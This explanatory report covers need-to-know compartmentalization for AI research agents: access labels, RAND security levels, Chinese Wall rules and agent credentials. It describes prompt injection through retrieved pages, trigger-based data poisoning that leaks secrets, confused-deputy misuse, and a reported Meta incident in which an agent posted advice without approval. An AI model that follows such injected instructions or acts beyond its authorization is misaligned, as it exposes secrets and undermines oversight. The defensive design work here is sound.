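# Applying need-to-know compartmentalization to AI research agents

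## What need-to-know means and why AI research agents strain it

Under a need-to-know rule, a person receives secret information only if their task requires it, whatever their rank or general clearance. Compartmentalization applies the rule across an institution by sorting secrets into separate sets and listing who may have access to each one. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have worked this way for generations, and AI laboratories have begun to do the same with the unpublished techniques behind their models. These laboratories now do much of their research through agents, which are language models that plan and carry out work with tools such as code, search and training jobs. An agent needs some of the laboratory's secrets to be useful, and one general model can work on every project at once.

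Compartments make a leak less likely by reducing the number of people who hold each secret. Suppose each holder has a 0.5% chance of letting a secret slip in a given year, independently of the others. With n holders, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, or about 5% for ten holders and 63% for two hundred. Compartments also limit the damage from a leak, because few people hold more than a part of the whole.

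### What counts as a research secret

A research secret is an unpublished technique or piece of know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American policy research organization RAND, uses the term "algorithmic insights" and defines them as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance, deployability or similar qualities. Some concern training itself, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others apply after the main training run, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers steer further training. Still others make finished models cheaper to run or get better answers from them. The definition covers both the idea and its working implementation,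 but excludes raw datasets, public machine-learning knowledge, and a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A training recipe, the full combination of techniques, settings and data choices behind a model, usually contains many such secrets.

These secrets are very valuable. Across language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, so better methods alone reduced it roughly threefold each year (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8). According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, someone who steals weights can run the model the same day, while someone who steals a training technique can apply it to one generation of models after another, but only with enough computing power, data and engineers. A thief without those resources could still sell the technique to someone who has them.

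Four properties determine how hard a secret is to guard. Size matters because one person can memorize a small secret and walk out with it. Access is the number of staff who must handle the secret to do their jobs. Medium is where the secret is kept, such as source code, a design document, slides for the leadership or a researcher's memory. Observability is how much outsiders can infer from a released product. Anyone who used an early reasoning model could see the basic idea, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. Two other properties affect how valuable the secret is to a thief. Transferability is how easily it can be applied to other models, hardware or tasks, and shelf life is how long it stays valuable before something better replaces it or a rival finds it independently.

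Guarding a secret differs from guarding a weights file mainly because a secret is much smaller. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. If the laboratory caps outgoing traffic from the servers that hold it at one megabyte per second, a thief needs more than eleven days to copy it out, which gives security staff time to notice. A secret that fits in a sentence takes up perhaps 200 bytes. That is too small for any usable cap to stop, it fits in a chat message or a file name, and a person can tell it to someone without using a computer.

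Important secrets can also be small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, which is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The same secret also tends to exist in several forms, and a thief needs only one of them. A recipe, for example, may be recorded in code and internal documents and remembered by its developers. Experts at RAND's May 2025 workshop accordingly put human intelligence threats, such as bribery and elicitation in conversation, at the top of their concerns.

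### Tiers, compartments and "tenting"

An access tier is a ranked level of sensitivity, such as internal, restricted or highly restricted. Clearance for one tier normally covers every tier below it. A compartment is a named set of secrets with its own list of people and agents allowed in, and it has no rank. A document's label states its tier and its compartments. To read the document, a person or agent needs clearance for that tier or higher and a place on the list of every compartment named.

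The second test blocks access that the first would allow. A researcher with the highest clearance whose job is cleaning training data cannot open a document about making models cheaper to run, even if it is merely restricted and so below her tier, because she is not on that compartment's list. With tiers alone, she could read everything in the laboratory, and so could anyone who stole her password. Compartment lists still only approximate need-to-know, because her name stays on the data-cleaning list on days when her task requires none of its secrets.

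OpenAI is the best-documented case of a lab that compartmentalizes information among its human staff. In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to the company, reported that it had tightened security. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarized the changes as stricter control of sensitive information and closer vetting of staff. The central practice was "information tenting", which, according to The Decoder, limited employees to projects for which they held specific clearance. When the reasoning model o1 was new and code-named Strawberry, only colleagues with access could discuss it with the people working on it. McKay, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, adds that the policy restricted what staff could discuss in shared spaces, and that the company introduced fingerprint scanners and kept proprietary technology on offline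 computers.

OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that the effort began in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of another. Tenting does little to prevent distillation, which requires only access to the public product. It makes more sense as a defense against spies, careless talk and departing staff.

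Evidence about other laboratories is thinner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five levels of protection for insights and say the lower ones largely extend established company controls and need-to-know practices. They think most leading developers might already have many of these lower-level measures. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, describes growing frustration among Google DeepMind's London staff over legally binding contract terms that limit what they may say. These terms restrict what staff tell outsiders but do not by themselves separate one team from another.

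### The parts of a research agent

A research agent is a language model plus the software around it. Google DeepMind describes this scaffolding, or "harness", as code that wraps a model and draws out abilities that do not emerge by default. For compartmentalization, the useful way to divide an agent is by where secret information can be stored.

| Part | What it is | How a secret gets into it or through it |
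|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers that make up the model | Training on internal code, documents or transcripts |
| Context | All the text that one running copy can see while it works | Task instructions, retrieved documents, results from tools |
| Retrieval | Software that searches internal stores and copies passages into the context | A search index that covers a compartment's files |
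| Tools | Functions the model can call, such as running code, searching the web or starting a training job | Commands, queries, output files and logs |
| Credentials | Digital keys that open files, services and computing clusters | A key that opens more than the task requires |
| Agent instance | One running copy, with its own context and credentials | Everything its context and keys can reach |
| Orchestrator | The program or agent that hands out tasks and collects results | Reports from instances in several compartments |

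In a typical task, the orchestrator starts an instance, places a task description in its context and issues it credentials. The model then produces text. When the scaffolding recognizes a tool request in that text, it runs the tool with the instance's credentials and adds the result to the context. The model continues from the longer context, and the loop repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the instance returns a report to the orchestrator.

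When the task ends, the laboratory can delete the context, along with any secret that existed only there. But copies often survive in logs, output files or a memory store that later instances can search. Secrets in the weights are present in every instance of the model from the start, and whether a laboratory can restrict access to them is a hard technical question.

### How much of the work agents do

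Leading laboratories now rely on agents for much of their daily research, although accounts of the effect differ. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues describe AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. In June 2026, Fortune reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and that the company's engineers shipped roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

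By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, according to Fortune (2026). These figures use public prices, not OpenAI's own costs. OpenAI also counted 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. The Rundown AI points out that this number converts agents' running time into eight-hour days, so it does not measure how much useful research they produce.

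Google is more reserved about its own progress. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and said that humans remain involved even where agents have automated parts of the work. According to *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said a month later that agents control a share of the lab's computing budget and run their own experiments for the next Gemini model.

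Agents are weaker at inventing techniques than at carrying them out. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether recent models could discover a training improvement as good as one from a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This suggests that many of the valuable ideas still start with people, but people must give those ideas to agents to have them built and tested. An agent has to see a secret technique to write the code for it.

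### How an agent differs from a human researcher

Human compartments depend on each person working in one place at a time and knowing mainly what they have learned there. Agents break this assumption because the same weights are used for every project. Google DeepMind has deliberately moved in this direction. Faisal reports that it now relies on a single general-purpose algorithm for both scientific work and products, where it once kept separate teams for specialized projects. If a laboratory trains its general model on one compartment's documents, it has in effect briefed every instance in all the others.

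Because instances of one model share weights, they are also likely to share weaknesses. If an attacker finds wording that makes one instance reveal its context, the same wording will probably work on many of the others. This makes two hundred instances riskier than two hundred employees, who fail more or less independently, so that a bribe that works on one will not work on most of the rest.

In other respects, agents are easier to manage than people. A laboratory can start an instance for a single task, give it only the documents the task requires, and wipe it afterwards. An employer can't erase what a researcher knows when they move to another team. RAND's list of threats includes former employees, who take what they know to their next job, a risk that deleting an instance avoids. A laboratory can therefore limit access by task much more closely for agents than for staff, provided the secrets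 stay out of the weights and the saved logs.

The threat of punishment helps keep human researchers from leaking information, but it works poorly on AI agents. A human researcher signs a confidentiality agreement and has a salary and a reputation to lose. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers over alleged mishandling of confidential information. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, every remaining employee could see the consequences of a breach. An agent signs no agreement and cannot be sued, and shutting down one instance does not deter the next. A laboratory therefore has to rely on what its systems physically allow and on the people who deploy the agents.

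Agents also tend to have broader knowledge than human staff. A specialist in data cleaning may not see why a stray remark about chip scheduling matters. A language model knows a wide range of public research, so an agent may be able to infer the rest from a fragment that would mean little to most staff.

### Three exposures

Secrets can escape through an agent in three ways, and each calls for different controls.

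The first is internal disclosure, in which a staff member learns a secret through an agent. For example, an engineer outside a compartment could ask a coding assistant with permission to search the whole codebase why a training script uses an odd setting. The assistant finds a design note from inside the compartment and explains the technique in its answer. The access log shows only an authorized search by the assistant's account. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools, such as coding assistants and research automation systems, "might inadvertently surface compartmentalized information to users who lack direct authorization to ...". They report that security practitioners at leading AI companies see this risk as a growing concern.

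The second exposure is theft, in which an intruder or a dishonest insider takes an agent's context, credentials or weights. A stolen context exposes the secrets of one task. Stolen credentials give the thief all of the agent's access until someone revokes them. Stolen weights give the thief a working model, including anything it absorbed in training, and can also reveal some of the methods used to build it.

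The third route is outbound leakage, in which an outsider reads what an agent sends out. Agents search the web, download software, file bug reports and draft papers. A search query that pairs two techniques nobody has publicly combined may reveal to the search provider what the laboratory is trying. An attacker can also provoke a leak, for example by poisoning training data so that a model sends out secrets when a trigger appears in its input. The Decoder describes an offline-by-default rule at OpenAI, under which internal systems need explicit approval for internet access. This would prevent much outbound leakage, but it would also cut a research agent off from new papers and software libraries unless someone inside brought in copies.

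## Drawing compartments and assigning agents to them

A laboratory that adopts need-to-know has to decide which secrets belong together, who may see each group and how strictly its systems enforce the boundaries. Security researchers wrote the main rules for these decisions in the 1970s and 1980s, for computers with human users. Most of the rules also work for agents, but a few controls rely on facts about people that do not hold for software.

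### Choosing the boundaries

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the number of compartments and their contents to each laboratory, because both depend on its research and on the attackers it expects. They suggest five boundaries as illustrations:

- new architecture designs, kept apart from techniques for processing training data
- methods for running models efficiently, kept apart from details of the deployment infrastructure
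- research prototypes, kept apart from production systems
- existing capabilities, kept apart from future research directions
- general advances in AI, kept apart from those specific to potentially dangerous capabilities

Some of these boundaries interfere with work less than others. Architecture and data work often belong to different teams already, so few people need to cross that boundary. A boundary between prototypes and production divides a project, because the engineers who ship a technique must learn it from the researchers who invented it. Smaller compartments limit the damage from a break-in, but they also lead to more requests to cross, since the number of pairs between which a question can arise grows from 6 with four compartments to 45 with ten.

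In RAND's worked scenario, the training-process team at FrontierOrg, an invented AI company, works in a compartment with the codeword ALPINE, and the data-curation team works in SUMMIT. The codewords were chosen to reveal nothing about the contents. Two more compartments, HARBOR and LANTERN, make the example large enough to show how the rules interact.

| Compartment | Team | Typical secret |
|---|---|---|
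| ALPINE | Training process | A recipe that reaches a given capability with much less computing power than competitors use |
| SUMMIT | Data curation | Rules for filtering and mixing training data |
| HARBOR | Inference | Methods that make finished models cheaper to run |
| LANTERN | Architecture | Designs for models that the company has not yet trained |

### Labels and clearance sets

The standard formal rules come from a model that Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began to develop at the American research organization MITRE. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, reduces it to two rules. Every document and every running program has a label (t, C), where t is a tier and C is a set of compartments. One label dominates another if its tier is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's:

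(t₁, C₁) dominates (t₂, C₂) if t₁ ≥ t₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂.

A program may read a document only if the program's label dominates the document's. It may write to a document only if the document's label dominates the program's, which stops it from copying secrets where readers with less clearance could find them. Suppose FrontierOrg starts an agent instance with the label (restricted, {SUMMIT}).

| Document | Label | Read? | Write? |
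|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | internal, no compartments | Yes | No |
| SUMMIT filtering guide | internal, {SUMMIT} | Yes | No |
| SUMMIT results log | restricted, {SUMMIT} | Yes | Yes |
| ALPINE meeting note | internal, {ALPINE} | No | No |
| ALPINE recipe | highly restricted, {ALPINE} | No | No |
| Joint ALPINE–SUMMIT study | restricted, {ALPINE, SUMMIT} | No | Yes |

In the last row, the instance may write to a study that it cannot read. This leaks nothing, but it could damage the study. Sandhu notes that some systems therefore let a program write only to documents with exactly its own label.

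The write rule applies to programs but not to people. Someone with a Secret clearance may write an unclassified memo because her employer trusts her to leave the secrets out. Programs are restricted because they may contain hidden code, as in Sandhu's example of a text editor that does its normal job while secretly copying the user's private file to a place where the editor's author can read it. An agent composes its own text, as a person does, but a malicious instruction in a web page it retrieves can steer it much as hidden code steers the editor. Laboratories should therefore apply the write rule to agents.

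*enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, uses Bell-LaPadula as its main access rule because unauthorized disclosure is the primary risk in the deployments it targets. It rejects role-based access as the main rule because a role doesn't indicate how sensitive the data is. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) builds Bell-LaPadula's read and write rules into a protocol for agent systems.

A reader's clearance set is the set of compartments they may enter. Each compartment is either in the set or out of it, so n compartments give 2ⁿ possible sets. FrontierOrg's four compartments give 16, and ten would give 1,024. Pairing each set with one of three tiers triples these counts, to 48 and 3,072 possible labels.

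Institutions use few of the possible combinations. Sandhu describes a military system with four levels and eight categories, which allow 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 labels. The system used 21, and none except the top label combined more than three categories. If a laboratory limits each instance to two compartments, it needs at most 11 clearance sets for four compartments and 56 for ten. An access system can easily store 1,024 sets, since each is only a list of names. The number becomes a problem if each set requires something expensive, such as its own model.

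A laboratory does not have to permit every combination of compartments. *Security theory for data flow and access control* (Logrippo, 2025) shows by example that attribute-based access control, which grants or denies access based on properties of the reader and the document, can enforce policies that do not form a complete lattice. FrontierOrg could, for instance, choose to have no label that combines ALPINE and LANTERN.

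### RAND's five levels, with an agent in Dr. Chen's place

A laboratory can enforce its labels with anything from an informal understanding to separate buildings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues arrange the options into five insight security levels (ISLs), each designed to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one before. ISL1 is designed to stop an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, ISL3 to stop crime syndicates and dishonest insiders, and ISL5 to stop a state that assigns a thousand specialists and up to $1 billion to a single operation.

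The framework's levels are informed estimates of what would stop an attacker. They rest mainly on expert judgment, and none come from measured break-ins. Twenty experts took part in a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten asynchronously, and the researchers also interviewed eight experts and searched the literature. They listed 44 attack vectors, or ways to obtain a secret, including 38 from an earlier RAND report on protecting weights and six new ones. Experts judged which attacks were feasible for each class of attacker and how well defenses would work, and the researchers used the gaps between the two to adjust the levels. The participants included four specialists in security engineering but only one in AI research and one in AI safety.

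In the scenario, Dr. Chen of the data-curation team is deciding which data to prioritize. She needs to know how the data mix affects the efficiency of the training team's recipe, but not the recipe itself. An agent working for her team could easily need the same information.

With no compartments, Chen asks a colleague for the recipe on Slack, and the colleague pastes all of it into a channel that dozens of employees can see. She then downloads it to her laptop. ISL1 adds secure logins, encryption and logs, but any employee can still open the training team's repository, so Chen reads the full recipe there. An agent with an ordinary employee's permissions could find the recipe in a routine search and copy it into its context without anyone deciding to share it.

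ISL2 introduces need-to-know as an informal practice. Chen can't open the repository by default, so she asks her manager, who asks the training team's lead, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. This depends on sensible people deciding what she needs. It offers little protection against agents, because an agent bypasses these people if its credentials open the repository, and a written instruction to stay out works only while the agent follows it. ISL2 also includes role-based permissions, so the laboratory can give its agents a role that excludes the repository.

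At ISL3, the company gives each compartment a codeword and a list of authorized people, and its access system blocks everyone else. ALPINE's owner approves Chen's request, and a researcher inside the compartment writes a sanitized summary that answers her question without revealing the recipe. Chen never sees an ALPINE document. The summary goes through a logged channel, where monitoring software raises an alert because this is the first transfer from ALPINE to SUMMIT.

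The access system works just as well on an agent. When a SUMMIT instance requests the recipe, the request fails, and the instance must send its question to ALPINE. But an agent can send hundreds of questions a day, far more than ALPINE's researchers can answer carefully. Agents also make monitoring harder. RAND expects monitoring to catch an insider who collects material from many compartments, but if each question comes from a new instance with a new identity, no single requester shows a pattern. The logs must therefore link every instance to the person or project behind it.

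The summary also breaks the Bell-LaPadula write rule, which bars a program that has read ALPINE's files from writing to a document labeled only SUMMIT. Sandhu says systems typically handle transfers through a sanitizing step as exceptions outside the model. The model's formal guarantee therefore doesn't cover the summary, and security depends on whoever reviews it.

ISL4 gives each compartment its own encryption keys. Two authorized people in ALPINE must now approve Chen's request. The summary carries a fingerprint unique to her copy, and a hardened transfer system re-encrypts it from ALPINE's keys to SUMMIT's. The operating system then tags any document she derives from it. An intruder who controls every SUMMIT server can learn about ALPINE only from the summaries ALPINE has already sent.

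Separate keys protect stored files, but a model has to work on decrypted text. If ALPINE and SUMMIT send their prompts to the same model servers, secrets from both pass through the same machines. Under ISL4, laboratories should minimize shared databases, file systems and services, and the same should apply to shared model servers. The laboratory should also keep people in the approval step, because two instances of one model share the same weaknesses and are a poor substitute for two approvers.

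At ISL5, the two teams work in separate, shielded facilities, and nobody may hold clearance for both compartments at once. Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who may see that it exists but not its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it to a handoff point on removable media under a two-person rule. RAND's experts disagreed about whether protection like this justifies the lost productivity.

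For agents, ISL5 means a separate copy of the model in each facility, on its own hardware. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites with strict partitions and one-way data links, and says that existing technology is enough to build them. No orchestrator could assign tasks in both facilities over a network. The copies can start identical without breaking the ban on shared personnel, provided the original model learned nothing from either compartment. If the laboratory later trains ALPINE's copy on ALPINE's work and installs it in SUMMIT, it has in effect transferred an employee who was fully briefed on ALPINE.

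### Which controls carry over

Authorization lists, codewords, encryption and access logs carry over to AI agents with few changes because they act on files and requests regardless of who the reader is, but controls that depend on a person's promises, memory or private life do not. At ISL3, for example, staff sign a separate nondisclosure agreement for each compartment. The agreement binds the researcher who starts an agent and reads its reports, but not the agent itself, so no researcher should be able to start an instance with more clearance than her own. Otherwise, she could ask it for material she is not cleared to read.

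Cooling-off periods also lose most of their purpose for AI agents. At ISL5, a human researcher who moves between top compartments may have to wait before starting work in the new one. During the wait she forgets details, and some of what she remembers goes out of date. A model's weights do not change in storage, so waiting helps only if the secret itself loses its value. If the secret was only ever in an instance's context, no wait is needed because the laboratory can wipe that context.

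Keeping each worker in one compartment is much easier with AI agents than with human researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this rule particularly challenging for AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. With agents, a laboratory can run one instance for ALPINE and another for SUMMIT at little extra cost, though someone still has to combine their results. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that language models, which developers typically train to serve one user in one context, do not reliably keep different parties' information apart. Giving one instance both compartments' files and instructing it not to mix them is therefore a weak safeguard.

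Limiting access task by task is also easier with AI agents than with people. Security specialists have recommended it since 1975, but according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), companies settled for permissions by role because nobody could reissue a person's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. The evaluation found this feasible, though not yet ready for deployment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to tie permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting agent identity. A SUMMIT instance that is only fixing a plotting script would then have no access to the filtering rules.

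### What a reader has already seen

Bell-LaPadula compares the reader's label with the document's and does not account for what the reader has read before. This is a weakness when two secrets are much more dangerous together than apart. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) addresses the same problem in finance, where an analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential plans must not advise its competitor.

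Their model groups rival companies into conflict-of-interest classes. A new analyst may open any company's files. After that, the system grants a request only if the files belong to a company she has already read about or to a class in which she has read nothing. If she reads Oil Company A's files first, she can still open Bank A's but not Oil Company B's. To apply the rule, the system keeps a table of who has read what.

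FrontierOrg could put ALPINE and SUMMIT in one conflict class, because someone with both the training recipe and the data rules could come close to reproducing its models. HARBOR and LANTERN would each have their own class. A new instance may start in any compartment. If it opens an ALPINE file, it can still open HARBOR and LANTERN files but never SUMMIT files. The rule excludes the four clearance sets that contain both ALPINE and SUMMIT, which leaves 12 of the 16.

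Brewer and Nash also prove that covering every file takes at least as many readers as there are companies in the largest conflict class. A consultancy may have to hire another analyst to serve another rival client, while FrontierOrg only has to start another agent instance.

Brewer and Nash argue that Bell-LaPadula cannot express the Chinese Wall policy, which bars an analyst who has read one company's files from reading a competitor's. Suppose an analyst falls ill and her manager wants a colleague to take over her files. Bell-LaPadula labels show what the colleague may read but not what he has already read, so the manager cannot tell whether the change is safe. Sandhu disagrees and expresses the policy with labels by letting a user's clearance rise as the user reads, until the next increase would give access to competitors' files. Either way, the system has to record what each user has read.

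The write rule in Brewer and Nash's model forbids writing to one company's files if the writer can read another company's unsanitized files. Suppose one instance has read ALPINE and HARBOR, and another has read SUMMIT and HARBOR. Without the rule, the first could copy an ALPINE finding into a HARBOR file, where the second could read it, and the wall between ALPINE and SUMMIT would fail. Under the rule, an instance that has read two compartments can write to neither, so an instance that has to produce results must read only one compartment.

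A laboratory also has to decide whose reading history to track. Brewer and Nash warn against treating each program a user runs as a separate reader, because the user could then open two rivals' files by using two programs. Agents make this loophole very easy to use. A researcher could start one instance in ALPINE and another in SUMMIT, neither with a conflicting history, and read both reports herself. An orchestrator that receives both reports has the same combined information. The laboratory therefore has to add what each instance reports to the history of the person or agent that receives it.

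A fresh instance starts with no history in its context. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which an orchestrator calls specialist agents and the software creates a new context for each call. A specialist sees only its standing instructions and the text the orchestrator passes to it, so it doesn't see the original task or the other specialists' outputs unless the orchestrator includes them. Starting fresh also solves a practical problem. An instance's label grows more restrictive as it reads, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that this can happen quickly.

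Shared memory can undo the fresh start, because a new instance that loads a shared file has in effect read whatever went into it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that serves a research group and saves one user's preferred crystallography methods to a common "playbook". When a colleague later asks about the group's activities, the agent may summarize the playbook and reveal unpublished work.

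Training has the same effect, and deleting a context does not reverse it. Sandhu says that a user who saw confidential files in another system should start with a clearance that reflects it, and the same applies to model weights. If FrontierOrg trained its general model on ALPINE's documents, every new instance should start with ALPINE in its history, and the system should refuse even its first request for a SUMMIT file. If the company trained the model on both compartments, every instance starts with a combination that the policy forbids, and changing its permissions cannot fix that.

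## Issuing credentials to large numbers of agents

A compartment list protects files only if a system checks it each time a person or program tries to open one. Systems make this check with credentials, which prove who is making a request and what they may do. A laboratory can manage credentials for a few hundred researchers partly by hand, but if it starts thousands of agent instances a day, software has to issue and withdraw the credentials.

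*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes common shortcuts that many companies have taken when giving agents credentials. Employees share their passwords with agents, run agents under their own accounts or give them long-lived keys. A service that receives a request then can't tell the agent from the employee. Companies often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds one can use it. NIST warns that even an agent with tight permissions may find abandoned credentials and use them to gain more access.

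### From start-up to revocation

Suppose Dr. Chen of FrontierOrg's data-curation team wants an agent to find out why a filter discards too much source code. In a well-designed system, the agent gets and loses access in five steps:

1. The launch software starts an instance and registers a unique identity for it, which it links to Chen and to the task.
2. A policy engine, the program that makes access decisions, compares the task with the compartment lists. It finds that the agent needs SUMMIT at the restricted tier and nothing else.
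3. A token service issues a token, a short signed record that names the instance, Chen and SUMMIT and expires in 30 minutes.
4. The agent's scaffolding attaches the token to every request. The file store checks the signature, expiry time and compartment before it opens anything, and it logs the request whether or not it succeeds.
5. The token expires. If the task is still running, the scaffolding asks for another and the policy engine checks again. If Chen cancels the task or security staff notice something odd, they revoke the token early.

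The scaffolding should keep the token out of the model's context. Otherwise, a malicious web page could persuade the model to print it.

Issuing the first credential is a circular problem, because a new instance needs some credential to prove that it deserves one. If the launch software gives every instance a starting password, anyone who steals that password can use it to get a credential. Workload identity avoids this by identifying a program from facts about how it is running. The best-known framework is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which the SPIRE software implements. A SPIRE component on the same machine uses the operating system to identify the calling process, then compares details such as its user account and software image with a list of registered programs. If they match, it gives the process a short-lived cryptographic identity. *Accelerating the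 Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists SPIFFE and SPIRE as one way to identify agents.

SPIFFE was designed for ordinary services, whose copies are interchangeable and can share one identity. Two agent instances, however, may run the same software for different people in different compartments, so the laboratory has to register each instance separately or put the person and the task in the token. A valid identity shows only that the right software is running, and the model inside may still have just read a malicious instruction.

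Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend attribute-based access control at ISL3 and above, with decisions that also consider circumstances such as the user's location and the state of the device. FrontierOrg could allow an agent's request only if Chen is on SUMMIT's list, her task is still open and the agent is running on a company cluster. If she leaves the compartment, her agents lose access at their next request.

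ISL3 also includes just-in-time access, under which an administrator gets elevated rights only for a stated reason, such as a support ticket, and loses them automatically after a set period. RAND's rule covers people who run the servers that hold secrets, not researchers who read documents, but a laboratory can apply it to agents' ordinary reading too. A related control, privilege bracketing, limits elevated rights to a particular job, time and system. An agent could read training logs with one token and receive a second, stronger one only for the minute it takes to restart a failed run.

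A revoked token can keep working until it expires, because many services verify its signature without contacting the issuer, which is faster. Checking every request with the issuer would avoid this delay, but all work would stop if the issuer failed. Short lifetimes are a reasonable compromise, since a 30-minute token stops working within half an hour even if the revocation never reaches a service. This works only if services verify the token on every request. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, warns that a system that checks permissions only at start-up lets an attacker exploit an outdated "allow" decision.

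Each log entry should record the instance, the person behind it, the task, the file and the decision. An intruder who can edit the log can hide a theft, so RAND recommends that, at ISL4, access records go on media that nobody can overwrite.

### Whose rights an agent should use

*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes two ways that agents run. Some work from start to finish with no active user, and others act for a user and carry that user's identity and intent into the task. For the second group, the laboratory has to decide whose rights the agent uses.

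Suppose an engineer on the lists for SUMMIT and HARBOR asks an agent to fix a data filter, a task that needs only SUMMIT.

| The agent acts with | It can open | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's full rights | SUMMIT, HARBOR | A mistaken or hijacked agent can take HARBOR secrets that the task never required |
| The rights of a service account that works for every team | ALPINE, SUMMIT, HARBOR, LANTERN | The engineer can reach ALPINE and LANTERN through the agent |
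| The overlap of the engineer's rights and the task's needs | SUMMIT | The task stalls if the policy engine leaves out something it needs |

Under need-to-know, an agent gets access only to compartments that its user may enter and its task also needs. Its tier is the lower of the user's and the task's.

The two sets also protect against different mistakes. If the policy engine misinterprets the task and adds ALPINE to T, the agent still can't open ALPINE because the engineer isn't on ALPINE's access list. But if a research director with access to all four compartments starts the same agent, U excludes nothing, and security depends entirely on interpreting the task correctly. A laboratory should therefore be strictest about T when its most senior staff start agents.

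When an agent has no active user, the laboratory can use the project's compartment list in place of U and make a named person responsible for the agent.

Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable". One answer is to give the agent narrow access at first and let it request more, but people can't review every request. If 2,000 sessions a day each make three requests and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews take 50 hours a day. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who see too many requests click "allow" without reading them. The policy engine should decide routine requests and leave people only the unusual ones, such as an agent's first request to enter another compartment.

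### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer access rights gets to use its rights on their behalf. The name comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy about a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who could not write to that file directly told the compiler to save some output under the file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

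An internal coding assistant becomes a confused deputy when it explains an ALPINE design note to a HARBOR engineer. It searches under its own service account, so the file store checks the assistant's rights instead of the engineer's. If the request carried both identities, the store would refuse it. The laboratory has to apply the same check to search results, because their previews can reveal secrets.

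The requester may be malicious rather than curious. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its account has permission to, even though the insider's does not. In another, an attacker exploits a procurement agent to approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made the requests.

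Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, describe how an attacker could also exploit an agent that acts as another's deputy, manipulating it into carrying out privileged operations for the other agent. They drafted their list of threats with generative AI and then had an expert review it, so the list is better evidence that such attacks are possible than that they have occurred.

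Limiting the assistant to rights that it and the engineer both have prevents the engineer from using the assistant's additional rights, but an outsider may still use the engineer's rights through the assistant. If the assistant reads a web page with hidden instructions, it may follow them with whatever access its token allows. Limiting the token to one compartment and a few actions reduces the damage.

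Meta had a serious security incident involving an internal AI agent in March 2026. The Information reported it in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, drawing on internal communications and an incident report. An engineer used the agent to analyze a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum, and the agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, a second employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours unauthorized employees could reach systems that held sensitive company and user data. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* gives the time as more than two hours. This was not a case of a confused deputy. Meta confirmed the incident, classed it as Sev 1, its second-highest level, and said that no user data was mishandled.

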